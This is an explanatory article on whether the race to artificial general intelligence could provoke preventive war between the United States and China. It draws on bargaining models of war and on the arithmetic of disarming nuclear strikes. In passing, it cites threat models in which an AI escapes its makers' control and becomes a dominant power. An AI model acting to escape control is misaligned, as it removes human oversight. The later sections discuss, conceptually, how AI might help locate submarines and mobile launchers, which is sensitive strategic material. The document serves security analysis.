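# The transition to AGI and the risk of war between great powers

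## What is the transition period, and who fears what in it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. The transition period begins when states see AGI as near and ends when the resulting balance of power has settled. Scholars of international security study this period because AGI might make one country far stronger than its rivals within a few years, and states that feared such a shift have started wars before. Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China, which lead the world in AI development and have nuclear weapons.

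A state that is falling behind may fear what its rival will do with AGI, and a state that gets AGI first may fear that its lead will not last. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a study by the American policy research organisation RAND, covers both fears. It examines the steps that states might take against each other's AI programmes, and considers how American and Chinese leaders would respond if the other side seemed about to win the race, or if their own side won and then faced challenges to its new dominance. Either fear could tempt a government to use force early, though several researchers who take the fears seriously still think war unlikely.

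### What the terms mean

The definition of AGI given above is close to the one in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. OpenAI defines it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour. Some researchers informally use a much narrower milestone, the point at which AI systems do AI research better than most human experts.

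These differences matter because the transition period begins when a state believes AGI is near. A government watching for automated AI research could reach that conclusion well before one waiting for capable robots. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a United States Senate subcommittee that nations' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and what head start it would give, could become as critical as the technology itself. A state could therefore enter the period by mistake, or later than its rival.

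Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It matters here because the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. An AI system that can do AI research could help to build a better system, which could help to build a better one still. Researchers call a fast version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues write that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, or quickly enough to give one of them a decisive lead. Some authors place the dangerous threshold at AGI and others at superintelligence, but if the loop is fast, AI would reach both at nearly the same time.

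A decisive strategic advantage is enough power for one actor to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position. It requires much more than an AGI monopoly, which means only that one state has AGI and no other does. A new system might run in a data centre for a long time before it changes what an army can do. Mitre notes that in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology has tended to matter more than inventing it. Consolidation is the process of turning a temporary lead into a position that rivals can no longer overturn. If the result becomes very hard to change, it is called lock-in.

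Nuclear weapons make it hard to gain a decisive advantage over a great power. A state with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, might fall far behind in wealth and conventional arms and still be able to ruin an attacker. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls guaranteed retaliation the true source of the Cold War's nuclear peace. A leader seeking a decisive advantage would have to find and destroy its nuclear rival's submarines and mobile launchers, stop the rival's missiles in flight, or discover some way around them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make this possible. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry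 World House. If Fearon is right, an AGI monopoly could make a state much richer and stronger without letting it safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and there is much less reason for either fear.

A preventive attack uses force now to stop an expected loss of relative power later, such as bombing a data centre because its owner might dominate the world in three years. A pre-emptive attack uses force because the attacker believes the other side is about to strike, such as firing at missile sites because the enemy is fuelling its missiles. Writers on AI often mix the two terms. Mazarr, for example, uses both for attacks on a rival's AI programme, most of which would be preventive. The distinction matters because a preventive attacker usually has time to wait and is acting on a forecast, and forecasts about AI have a poor record. A government that expects a preventive attack also acquires a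 pre-emptive reason to attack first.

### Who expects to lose ground, stage by stage

The transition period has three stages: the approach to AGI, the point when one state first has it, and the contest that follows until the balance of power settles.

During the approach, several states are working towards AGI and none has it. The follower can live with today's balance of power but expects a worse one, and it has little reason to trust the leader's promises about how it will behave once it is stronger. This is the commitment problem. Mazarr writes that the follower may fear economic, technological and military subjugation, and also that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everybody. A cautious leader could share this last fear, because it does not depend on being behind.

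As AGI approaches, it may be unclear which state is the follower. AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise. Two governments could both believe they are ahead, or both believe they are behind. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, calls this period the "pre-AGI zone" and considers it more dangerous than AGI's arrival, because states know so little about each other's capabilities and intentions. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sees the danger in the speed of the race, which he expects to lead companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security.

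The second stage begins when one state has AGI and its rivals do not. The loss that the follower feared has now happened, or at least begun. The leader now has reason to fear that its relative advantage is as large as it will ever be and will shrink. Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues that the frontier companies are far from able to stop skilled state attackers from stealing their work. Even if the United States stays in front, he writes, other states will not be far behind by default, and computing power will be their main constraint. A leader that believes this must choose, as the follower did earlier, between acting now and accepting a weaker position later.

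Burdette and Demelash compared three scenarios of how such pressures might lead to war. They thought war was unlikely, but that a war to preserve an AGI monopoly was more likely than a war to prevent one. Their judgement is reasoned, but it concerns a situation that has never occurred, so it deserves moderate weight. It is still a useful reminder that the leader might start a war, which readers who have only heard about a desperate follower would overlook.

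In the third stage, the leader tries to consolidate its lead, while the follower tries to build its own AGI, steal one, or make itself too hard to coerce. If AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, even a lead of a few months could widen, and the follower has more to fear each month. If stolen designs, talent and computing power spread faster than the leader can exploit its position, the leader has more to fear. Neither government can see the other's programme clearly, so each could believe that time favours the other. This is probably the most dangerous combination of beliefs in the transition period.

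The balance of power could settle with one state securely dominant, or with several states that have AGI and cannot disarm one another. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI system that has escaped human control could itself become the dominant power, an outcome that older theories of rising powers did not have to consider.

Some experts doubt the stages will be so distinct. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a long series of small steps, at different times in different fields, with many of the gains taking years to reach factories and armed forces. If so, there may be no single moment when one state "has" superintelligence and can impose its will on its rivals. The three stages fit a sudden jump best. If progress is gradual, they would apply to each capability separately, and a state might lead in finding software vulnerabilities while trailing in drones. Whether this would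 reassure governments depends on which capabilities they trail in. A government that learned its rival would soon be able to track all its submarines would take little comfort from leading in biology. Mazarr also accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden shift might act on that belief even if it were wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

Rendall and colleagues trace the worry about rising rivals back to Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to apply it to AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent system could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, a position he called a decisive strategic advantage. An actor that fully used this advantage might create what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Rendall and colleagues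 draw on the book's discussion of how rivals might react when they argue that a state would be especially likely to risk war if it could see that the other side's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom's argument applied to any project, public or private. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned it into an argument about great-power rivalry in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. One of the essays is titled "The free world must prevail". Rendall and colleagues count him among the writers who worry that superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Also in 2024, a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

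RAND's research initiative on the question began in December 2023, according to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. In February 2025 Mitre and Predd published a paper that sorted the subject into five hard national security problems, and in March Mitre presented them to the Senate. First, AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not respond in kind. Second, it might shift the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopt it and the advantage in old contests, such as the one between hiding and finding, changes sides. Third, it might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons. Fourth, it might become an actor in its own right, beyond its makers' control. Fifth, the pursuit of AGI could itself create instability and lead to conflict, whatever the technology turns out to do, because governments might misjudge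 how close a rival is to AGI or what that rival intends.

Instability is the problem that most directly concerns the transition period, but states' motives come from the prospect of a wonder weapon or a slower shift in power. A follower who expects a wonder weapon thinks it has limited time to act. A follower who expects a slow shift has time to catch up, and a leader who expects one may doubt that its monopoly will be worth much before it ends. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) considered the case of a sudden advantage and argued that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, a claim known as mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and enduring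 advantage. The follower fears that the advantage will be overwhelming, while the leader worries that it will not endure.

### How near the period may be

By October 2026, measured AI progress was fast, but forecasts still differed widely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, of January 2026, gave three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026 METR gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The laboratories also report that AI is taking over parts of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision,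 up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. That month OpenAI said that it had reached an "automated research intern" by its own measurements, and it aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Brundage predicted in Kreps and colleagues that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps, in the same volume, assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI, and the median forecast was 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives this century. Differing definitions explain some of the spread in these forecasts,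 but surely not all of it.

Whether the transition period has begun depends on what governments believe, and the evidence about their beliefs is mixed. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues describe an American narrative of a race already under way, but write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr similarly writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts, by most reports, see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. In his account, neither side yet sees strategic defeat approaching.

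## Why would states fight over a shift in power that has not happened yet?

A state that expects to lose power relative to a rival has a reason to fight early. That alone does not explain a war, because the rising state has a reason to avoid fighting while it is still weak, and it could offer concessions. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why the two states would not make a deal, and most later models build on his answer. Fearon also doubts that AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence.

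### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war would produce. Fearon gives the example of two players who must divide $100. They can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player on average, so both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if a state would win a war with probability p, it should accept any share of the stakes larger than p minus the damage it would suffer in the war, and its rival should be willing to concede any share smaller than p plus the damage the rival would suffer. A more destructive war therefore widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

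The result rests on fairly mild assumptions. It assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their state's survival, and that they can divide the stakes or compensate each other in some other way. It also assumes that, although they may disagree about who would win, they know they cannot both be right.

An explanation of a war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from settling, as well as why a government expected to gain from fighting. Fearon accepts that some leaders are irrational and that others start wars whose burdens fall on their citizens, and he thinks both causes matter in practice. But he concluded that war could happen without them, either because states have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or because they cannot commit themselves to keeping a deal.

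### Why a deal might fail

Each government knows things about its own forces and its willingness to fight that the other does not. If both players in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. The governments could share what they know, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and sometimes to hide it. Before the war of 1904–05, Fearon writes, Japan could not convince Russia that its forces were good simply by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A government with a secret AI capability would face the same problem, because proving that it had the capability would make it less useful.

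Private information explains many crises, but Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that it explains others badly. In most models where private information causes war, states would not fight if they learned the truth about each other. Britain, by contrast, became more willing to fight in the late 1930s as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell's account implies that better information would not have prevented the war, though he acknowledges that this is a counterfactual judgement. Transparency between AI programmes might likewise remove private information as a cause of war but leave another cause in place.

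Fearon also considers stakes that nobody can divide, such as the Spanish throne, which was the immediate issue in the Franco-Prussian War. He finds this less convincing as a cause of war, because states can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another one, or take turns. Powell goes further, arguing that two states that would each have some probability of winning an indivisible prize in a war could hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the damage of fighting. If they fight anyway, it is because they could not trust the loser to accept the result. Being first to AGI looks like an indivisible prize, but if Powell is right, the main difficulty is what the winner and loser would do afterwards.

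The commitment problem arises because no court or police force can hold a great power to its word. A rising state will have no reason to honour generous terms once it can get better ones. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" when its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later. This can happen without any distrust of the rival's character, even if the two governments understand each other perfectly and both want to avoid war.

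### How large the shift has to be

Powell found the same mechanism in research on coups, civil wars and wars between states. Two sides share a flow of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future shares. Either can use force to lock in a share, but this destroys some of the benefits, and their relative strength changes over time. Until the weaker side becomes strong, it must offer its rival enough to prevent a fight. It can only give so much today, so the rest of the offer consists of promises that it may later want to break. If what it gives today, plus the promises it would still want to keep, is worth less than what the rival could get by fighting now, the rival fights. This can happen even when both sides have full information.

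A small model shows what "large" and "rapid" mean here. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters. Suppose two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period, forever. With a discount factor d of 0.9, a benefit that arrives next period is worth 0.9 times as much as the same benefit today, and the whole flow is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and the winner would take the entire flow. War would also reduce the declining state's payoff by c in every period from now on. Next period its chance of winning will fall by s and stay there.

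If the declining state fights now, it expects p − c in each period:

Value of war now = (p − c)/(1 − d)

If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for in this period is that the rising state hands over the entire flow, worth 1. From the next period the rising state sets the terms and offers only enough to make war unattractive. War would by then be worth p − s − c per period to the declining state, so that is all it gets, and if the figure is negative it gets nothing:

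Value of peace = at most 1 + d × max(0, p − s − c)/(1 − d)

Let p be 0.5 and c be 0.2. For the declining state, war is worth 3 and peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × (0.3 − s), which drops below 3 once s exceeds about 0.08. A fall in its chance of victory from 50% to 42% is therefore enough to make war the better choice, even though its losses from fighting would equal two-fifths of what it could expect to win.

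Speed matters because the rising state can only compensate its rival with what it has before the shift. In this example, a loss of 0.3 in a single period would lead to war, but the same loss spread over ten steps of 0.03 would not, because the rising state could compensate its rival for each step as it came. If AI changes the balance of power as gradually as Mazarr expects, the temptation to attack would be much weaker than if AGI changes it within a year.

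The threshold of 0.08 applies if the rising state, once strong, keeps everything the two states save by not fighting. Powell's condition for war is stricter because it uses the most that the rising state could credibly promise its rival, which is everything except what it could later take by force. Suppose the rising state would also lose 0.2 per period by fighting. After the shift it could get 0.3 + s per period from war, so it could leave its rival as much as 0.7 − s. The declining state then gains from war only if s exceeds about 0.48, which would cut its chance of victory from even to almost none. The difference between the two thresholds comes entirely from what the declining state expects its rival to do with its new strength, so signals of restraint might matter.

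The rising state might also give away some of its strength. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did, which reduced the incentive to attack them. Such concessions are risky, however. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. Handing over computing power would carry a similar risk, since it would leave a state weaker in the next round of bargaining.

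If the losses from war are large enough, no shift in power can make fighting worthwhile for the declining state. With c at 0.45, fighting now is worth only 0.5 in total to that state, less than the 1 that the rising state can hand over in the first period alone. The declining state would therefore accept any peace rather than fight, which is a simple version of the case for nuclear deterrence.

That conclusion depends on the zero in the formula, which means that the worst possible peace is to lose everything in dispute. A government that feared conquest, or the end of its political system, might consider such a peace worse than the losses of war. Without the floor of zero, the rising state can push its rival down to what the rival would get from a war it was much less likely to win. With c at 0.45, the declining state then does better by fighting once s exceeds about 0.11. Raising c to 2,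 so that the losses from war in every period are twice the value of the entire stake, lifts the threshold only to about 0.28. But the declining state would then have to regard life under its rival's domination as nearly as bad as the ruin of war. That is a lot to believe if c stands for a nuclear exchange, and whether a nuclear-armed follower would attack depends partly on whether its leaders could believe it.

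The historian A. J. P. Taylor, quoted by Fearon, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have credibly promised restraint toward Austria-Hungary in the Balkans once it was stronger. But the Germans also seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made Germany much more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war on its own. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular crisis ends in war. If so, the theory can help identify dangerous periods but cannot predict whether war will occur in them.

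### How this differs from an advantage in striking first

A state may also be tempted to attack because whoever moves first is more likely to win. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust the other not to. Between states, no settlement is stable if attacking rather than defending raises a state's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of the stakes. If each side would lose 20% of the value of the stakes by fighting, their combined losses are 40%. A state that would win 75% of the time by attacking and 25% by defending gains 50 percentage points by going first, so no division of the stakes would keep both sides from attacking.

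A preventive attack needs no advantage from surprise, whereas pre-emption usually depends on one. The declining state in the earlier model gains by fighting before a certain date, and it would gain just as much if its rival fired the first shot. A gunslinger who pre-empts gains by firing before his opponent, even if neither will ever be stronger than he is today.

First-strike advantages and shifts in power have similar underlying mathematics. Powell shows that a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so accepts a sudden fall in its own strength. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but he finds none who argued that one side would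 always want to attack however they settled their disputes. They had already been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that these advantages make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals that both sides would keep.

### When the shift is uncertain or hidden

In the models so far, both states know when the shift in power will come and how large it will be. Nobody knows the timing or size of a shift caused by AGI, and researchers have since tried to account for this kind of uncertainty.

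In 2014, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analyzed the case in which the rising state chooses whether to create the shift, for example by building a new weapon. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters the rising state and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, the rising state may hope to finish the weapon before the rival can act. Knowing this, the rival may attack on suspicion alone, and will sometimes attack a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro applied the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Transparency helps more in their account than in Powell's, because the rising state chooses whether to create the shift and a threat can deter it from doing so. It is less clear that a threat could deter AI progress that came from ordinary commercial research.

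*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models a state that has a new weapon and knows its rival is developing one, but not when the rival will succeed. The rival has some chance of acquiring the weapon in each period. War occurs only if the resulting shift in power would exceed the two sides' combined costs of war and is likely enough to happen soon. Suppose the owner has a 90% chance of victory while it alone has the weapon and a 40% chance afterwards, war costs each side 0.2 per period, and d is again 0.9. By the paper's formula, the owner prefers war only if the rival's chance of success exceeds one in three per period. Below that, the owner does better to keep the peace and benefit from its advantage, including the concessions it brings, for as long as it lasts. A state with an AGI monopoly could reason in the same way.

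A weapons programme usually becomes more likely to succeed as it matures, which makes a rival more tempted to attack. A rival willing to fight to stop the programme may still wait until the weapon is close, because waiting postpones the harm of war, but it risks the developing state getting lucky and finishing early. Bas and Coe point out that this gives the developing state a reason to hide its progress as well as its intentions. If the rival could watch every step, it would know exactly when success was imminent and would have the strongest incentive to attack then. If it could see nothing, it would have to guess from its own experience with the technology, and might never think the chance of success in any one period was high enough to justify a war.

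*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that chooses whether to invest in nuclear weapons and a rival that sees its progress imperfectly. The model produces weapons that arrive by surprise, crises over suspected progress, and possibly "mistaken" preventive wars. In later work, Bas and Coe found that a deal to stop a programme is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces it. A state that expects such an offer will refuse an early deal and keep building. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to negotiate limits on AGI well before it arrives, although the research concerns nuclear weapons, which are easier to define.

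In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, war can break out before either state has the weapon, if one state expects to lose the race or fears that a war will follow once either side has won. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears only the peace terms it would have to accept later, because power shifts in one direction and the rising state has no reason to start a war. When either side might get the weapon first, it is also rational to fear a future war. This gives some support to Sarah Kreps's view that the approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. But Bas and Coe also argue that uncertainty about what the next technology will do makes such an early war less likely, and there is plenty of uncertainty about what AGI will do.

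### What the model leaves out

In all of these models, the state is a single actor with a single set of interests. Powell shows that when a state is instead divided into factions, war can occur between two states that would never have fought as single actors. Suppose that winning a war would make the governing faction more likely to stay in power. The opposition cannot credibly promise to look after the faction once it has lost office, so the faction may prefer a large share of what is left after a war to a smaller share of what peace would bring, even though the country as a whole would be better off at peace.

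In the model, both governments also know the true values of p, s and c. Fearon notes that because war is complicated, analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions, and he suggests that such errors may cause more disagreements about relative power than secret information does. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances because an opponent refused to back down. With AGI, a government could misjudge the shift itself. If it wrongly expected its chance of victory to fall by 0.3, it would attack in the same circumstances as a government that expected the same fall and was right.

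Most of these models also leave out the cost of keeping the peace. Powell points out that a state must pay for its defences year after year, and might prefer war if deterring its rival for ever would cost more than trying to eliminate that rival. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". He apparently believed that deterrence would work, but worried that the country could not afford it. An expensive AI arms race with no end in sight could lead a government to the same thought, even if it expected no shift in power.

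Finally, war in the basic model settles the matter permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that commitment problems, as scholars had specified them, do not fully explain war, because they do not explain how fighting would remove the problem and allow peace to return. This gap is serious for AI, because a state could destroy its rival's data centres and find a few years later that the rival had rebuilt them.

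An attack might also be much smaller than a war. Bas and Coe leave limited attacks out of their model because, they argue, states would launch them for the same reasons as a full war. They add that such an attack would presumably be less destructive but might have to be repeated. They are probably right about the reasons, but smaller losses can make a limited attack worthwhile when a full war is not. When c is 0.45, full war is never worthwhile. Suppose that in this case the two states share the flow of benefits equally until the shift, after which the declining state gets nothing. A strike that delays the shift by three periods preserves benefits worth about 1.2 to the declining state today. To prevent the strike, the rising state could offer its own half of the current flow, worth 0.5. The strike would still be worthwhile if the attacker's losses from it were less than about 0.7, provided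 that it did not start the war that both sides want to avoid.

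## Could AGI overturn the military balance between nuclear powers?

In the bargaining models, a declining state won't fight if its losses would be heavy enough, and between nuclear powers those losses would come mainly from retaliation. AGI could weaken this restraint in two ways, both of which depend on it defeating a second-strike capability. First, if AGI let the leading state destroy its rival's nuclear forces, the leader could fight without unbearable losses. Second, a rival that expected to lose its surest protection this way might think that bad enough to justify a terrible war now.

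*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says that to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leading state would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. It reports that a forthcoming analysis by Coates finds such an advantage unlikely for this reason, but that analysis deserves little weight until others can read it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) adds that AI would have to raise military power quickly, because other states could develop their own systems and keep up if the gains were gradual.

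Aschenbrenner believes that AI will meet these conditions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large AI lead could undo mutual deterrence. Fearon disagrees, as do Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official. Winter-Levy and Lalwani made their case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it in detail in an 80,000 Hours interview published in March 2026. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) treats the survival of deterrence as a more important question than who wins the race, because the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and everyone will be in danger if it fails,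 whoever wins.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9%, the chance of destroying all of them rises to about 90%.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives, if failures are independent | Possible range if failures are linked |
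|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% | 0 to 90% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 0 to 99% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 90 to 99.9% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 99% | 99 to 99.99% |

An attacker's chance of destroying every launcher depends heavily on the size of the arsenal. With a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, an attacker would have an 82% chance of eliminating a force of 20, but only a 13% chance of eliminating a force of 200. To destroy a launcher, the attacker has to find it, tell it apart from decoys, keep track of it and hit it. If each of those four steps worked 99.9% of the time, the chance of destroying an entire arsenal of 100 launchers would be about 67%.

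Real failures would be correlated. An attacker who stole the schedule of launcher movements might find nearly all the launchers, while one whose software mistook a new kind of decoy for real ones might miss nearly all of them. Common causes like these make all-or-nothing outcomes more likely. In the extreme case, a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher gives a 99% chance of destroying all 100 and a 1% chance of destroying none. Correlation can also favour the defender. If the first explosions warned the remaining crews, hitting some launchers would make it harder to hit others, and in principle exactly one could survive every time, even with the same 0.99 chance per launcher.

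If the chance of destroying each launcher is 0.999, such links can hardly change the chance of complete success. The attacker's main problem is then knowing whether 0.999 is correct. Suppose it is 80% sure, and thinks the true figure is otherwise 0.9 for every launcher. Its chance of complete success falls to 72%, and it faces a one-in-five risk that about ten launchers will survive.

This is the mathematical side of Fearon's objection in Kreps and colleagues. He cannot see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test realistically. Engineers can run an air traffic system every day and correct its faults, but an attacker would get only one attempt at a disarming strike. The objection is strong but incomplete, because a state can test part of the operation. It could track its rival's submarines for years in peacetime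 and compare its predictions of their positions with later sightings. But it could not test the simultaneous attack or learn which countermeasures the rival was saving for a war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state would have to gain from a successful first strike to justify the attempt. If the strike succeeds with probability π, retaliation after a failure does damage D, and the attacker pays a cost I either way, the prize must be worth at least:

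V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

If we ignore I, the prize must be worth about 1.7 times the damage from retaliation (D) to justify an attack when π is 0.37, and about a tenth of D when π is 0.9. If D means the destruction of the attacker's major cities, even a tenth is enormous. The formula assumes that waiting has no disadvantage. A state that feared its rival's growing strength would attack for a smaller prize. The paper claims that the AGI race differs from a nuclear standoff because whoever reaches AGI first will dominate absolutely, leaving the loser unable to retaliate. This argument assumes that AGI would bring such dominance, which Fearon disputes.

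The formula also treats every failure as equally bad. With 100 launchers and a 0.99 chance of destroying each one, there is a 92% chance that no more than two survive. Most academic theorists of deterrence would say that this makes little difference, since even a few warheads would be devastating. American policy has long reflected a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. Winter-Levy points out that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question rather than a technical one. AI could therefore make a first strike look somewhat less suicidal without making it safe, and how much that matters would depend on the leader and the stakes. Keeping the number of survivors low helps less against submarines, because a single one might carry as many as 200 warheads.

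### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To disarm a rival that has submarines at sea, an attacker would have to locate all of them at the same time. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines. But modern submarines make little noise, and the oceans are getting louder as shipping grows. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

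AI might help find submarines by combining weak evidence from many sensors. Sonar could pick up faint sounds, magnetic detectors could register the disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar might spot tiny wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow a suspected submarine. But a drone's battery doesn't last long, and a network covering the whole ocean would need sensors in waters where the rival could sabotage them. A defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China tend to keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if submarines in the oceans ever became easy to find, the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior, Russia to Lake Baikal and China to Lake Qinghai.

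The best argument that submarines may become vulnerable is that AI could speed up research on how to detect them. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that a decade of research produces a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners could have expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

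Pruet and colleagues suggest one way AI might begin to make submarines easier to track, though they offer it as an illustration, not a forecast. Superconductors can detect very small magnetic disturbances, and materials that superconduct at higher temperatures would be more practical to use at sea. Generative AI shows promise in the search for such materials, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. The paper also lists better drone batteries among the advances that could affect deterrence, and these would remove one obstacle to tracking submarines.

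Even a century of progress might not make the ocean transparent. The magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so doubling the detection range takes a sensor about eight times as sensitive, even before accounting for background noise. AI could also help the defender design quieter hulls and better decoys. The greater worry is that detection could improve faster than submarines can be replaced. A navy expects to use a new submarine for decades, while its rival could replace sensors and software every few years. The defender would at first have to rely on changes it could make quickly, such as decoys and better-protected patrol areas.

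Mobile missile launchers are probably easier targets. They drive between hiding places under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting, and can move at night or under thick cloud. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to finding them, because the United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can read, and many photographs of the launchers exist to train software. An attacker would also not need to know a launcher's exact position, since it could bombard the whole area where the launcher might be with nuclear weapons. In open country, that area grows with the square of the time since the launcher was last seen, so halving the time would cut the area to a quarter. By shortening that time, AI could greatly reduce the number of warheads such an attack would need.

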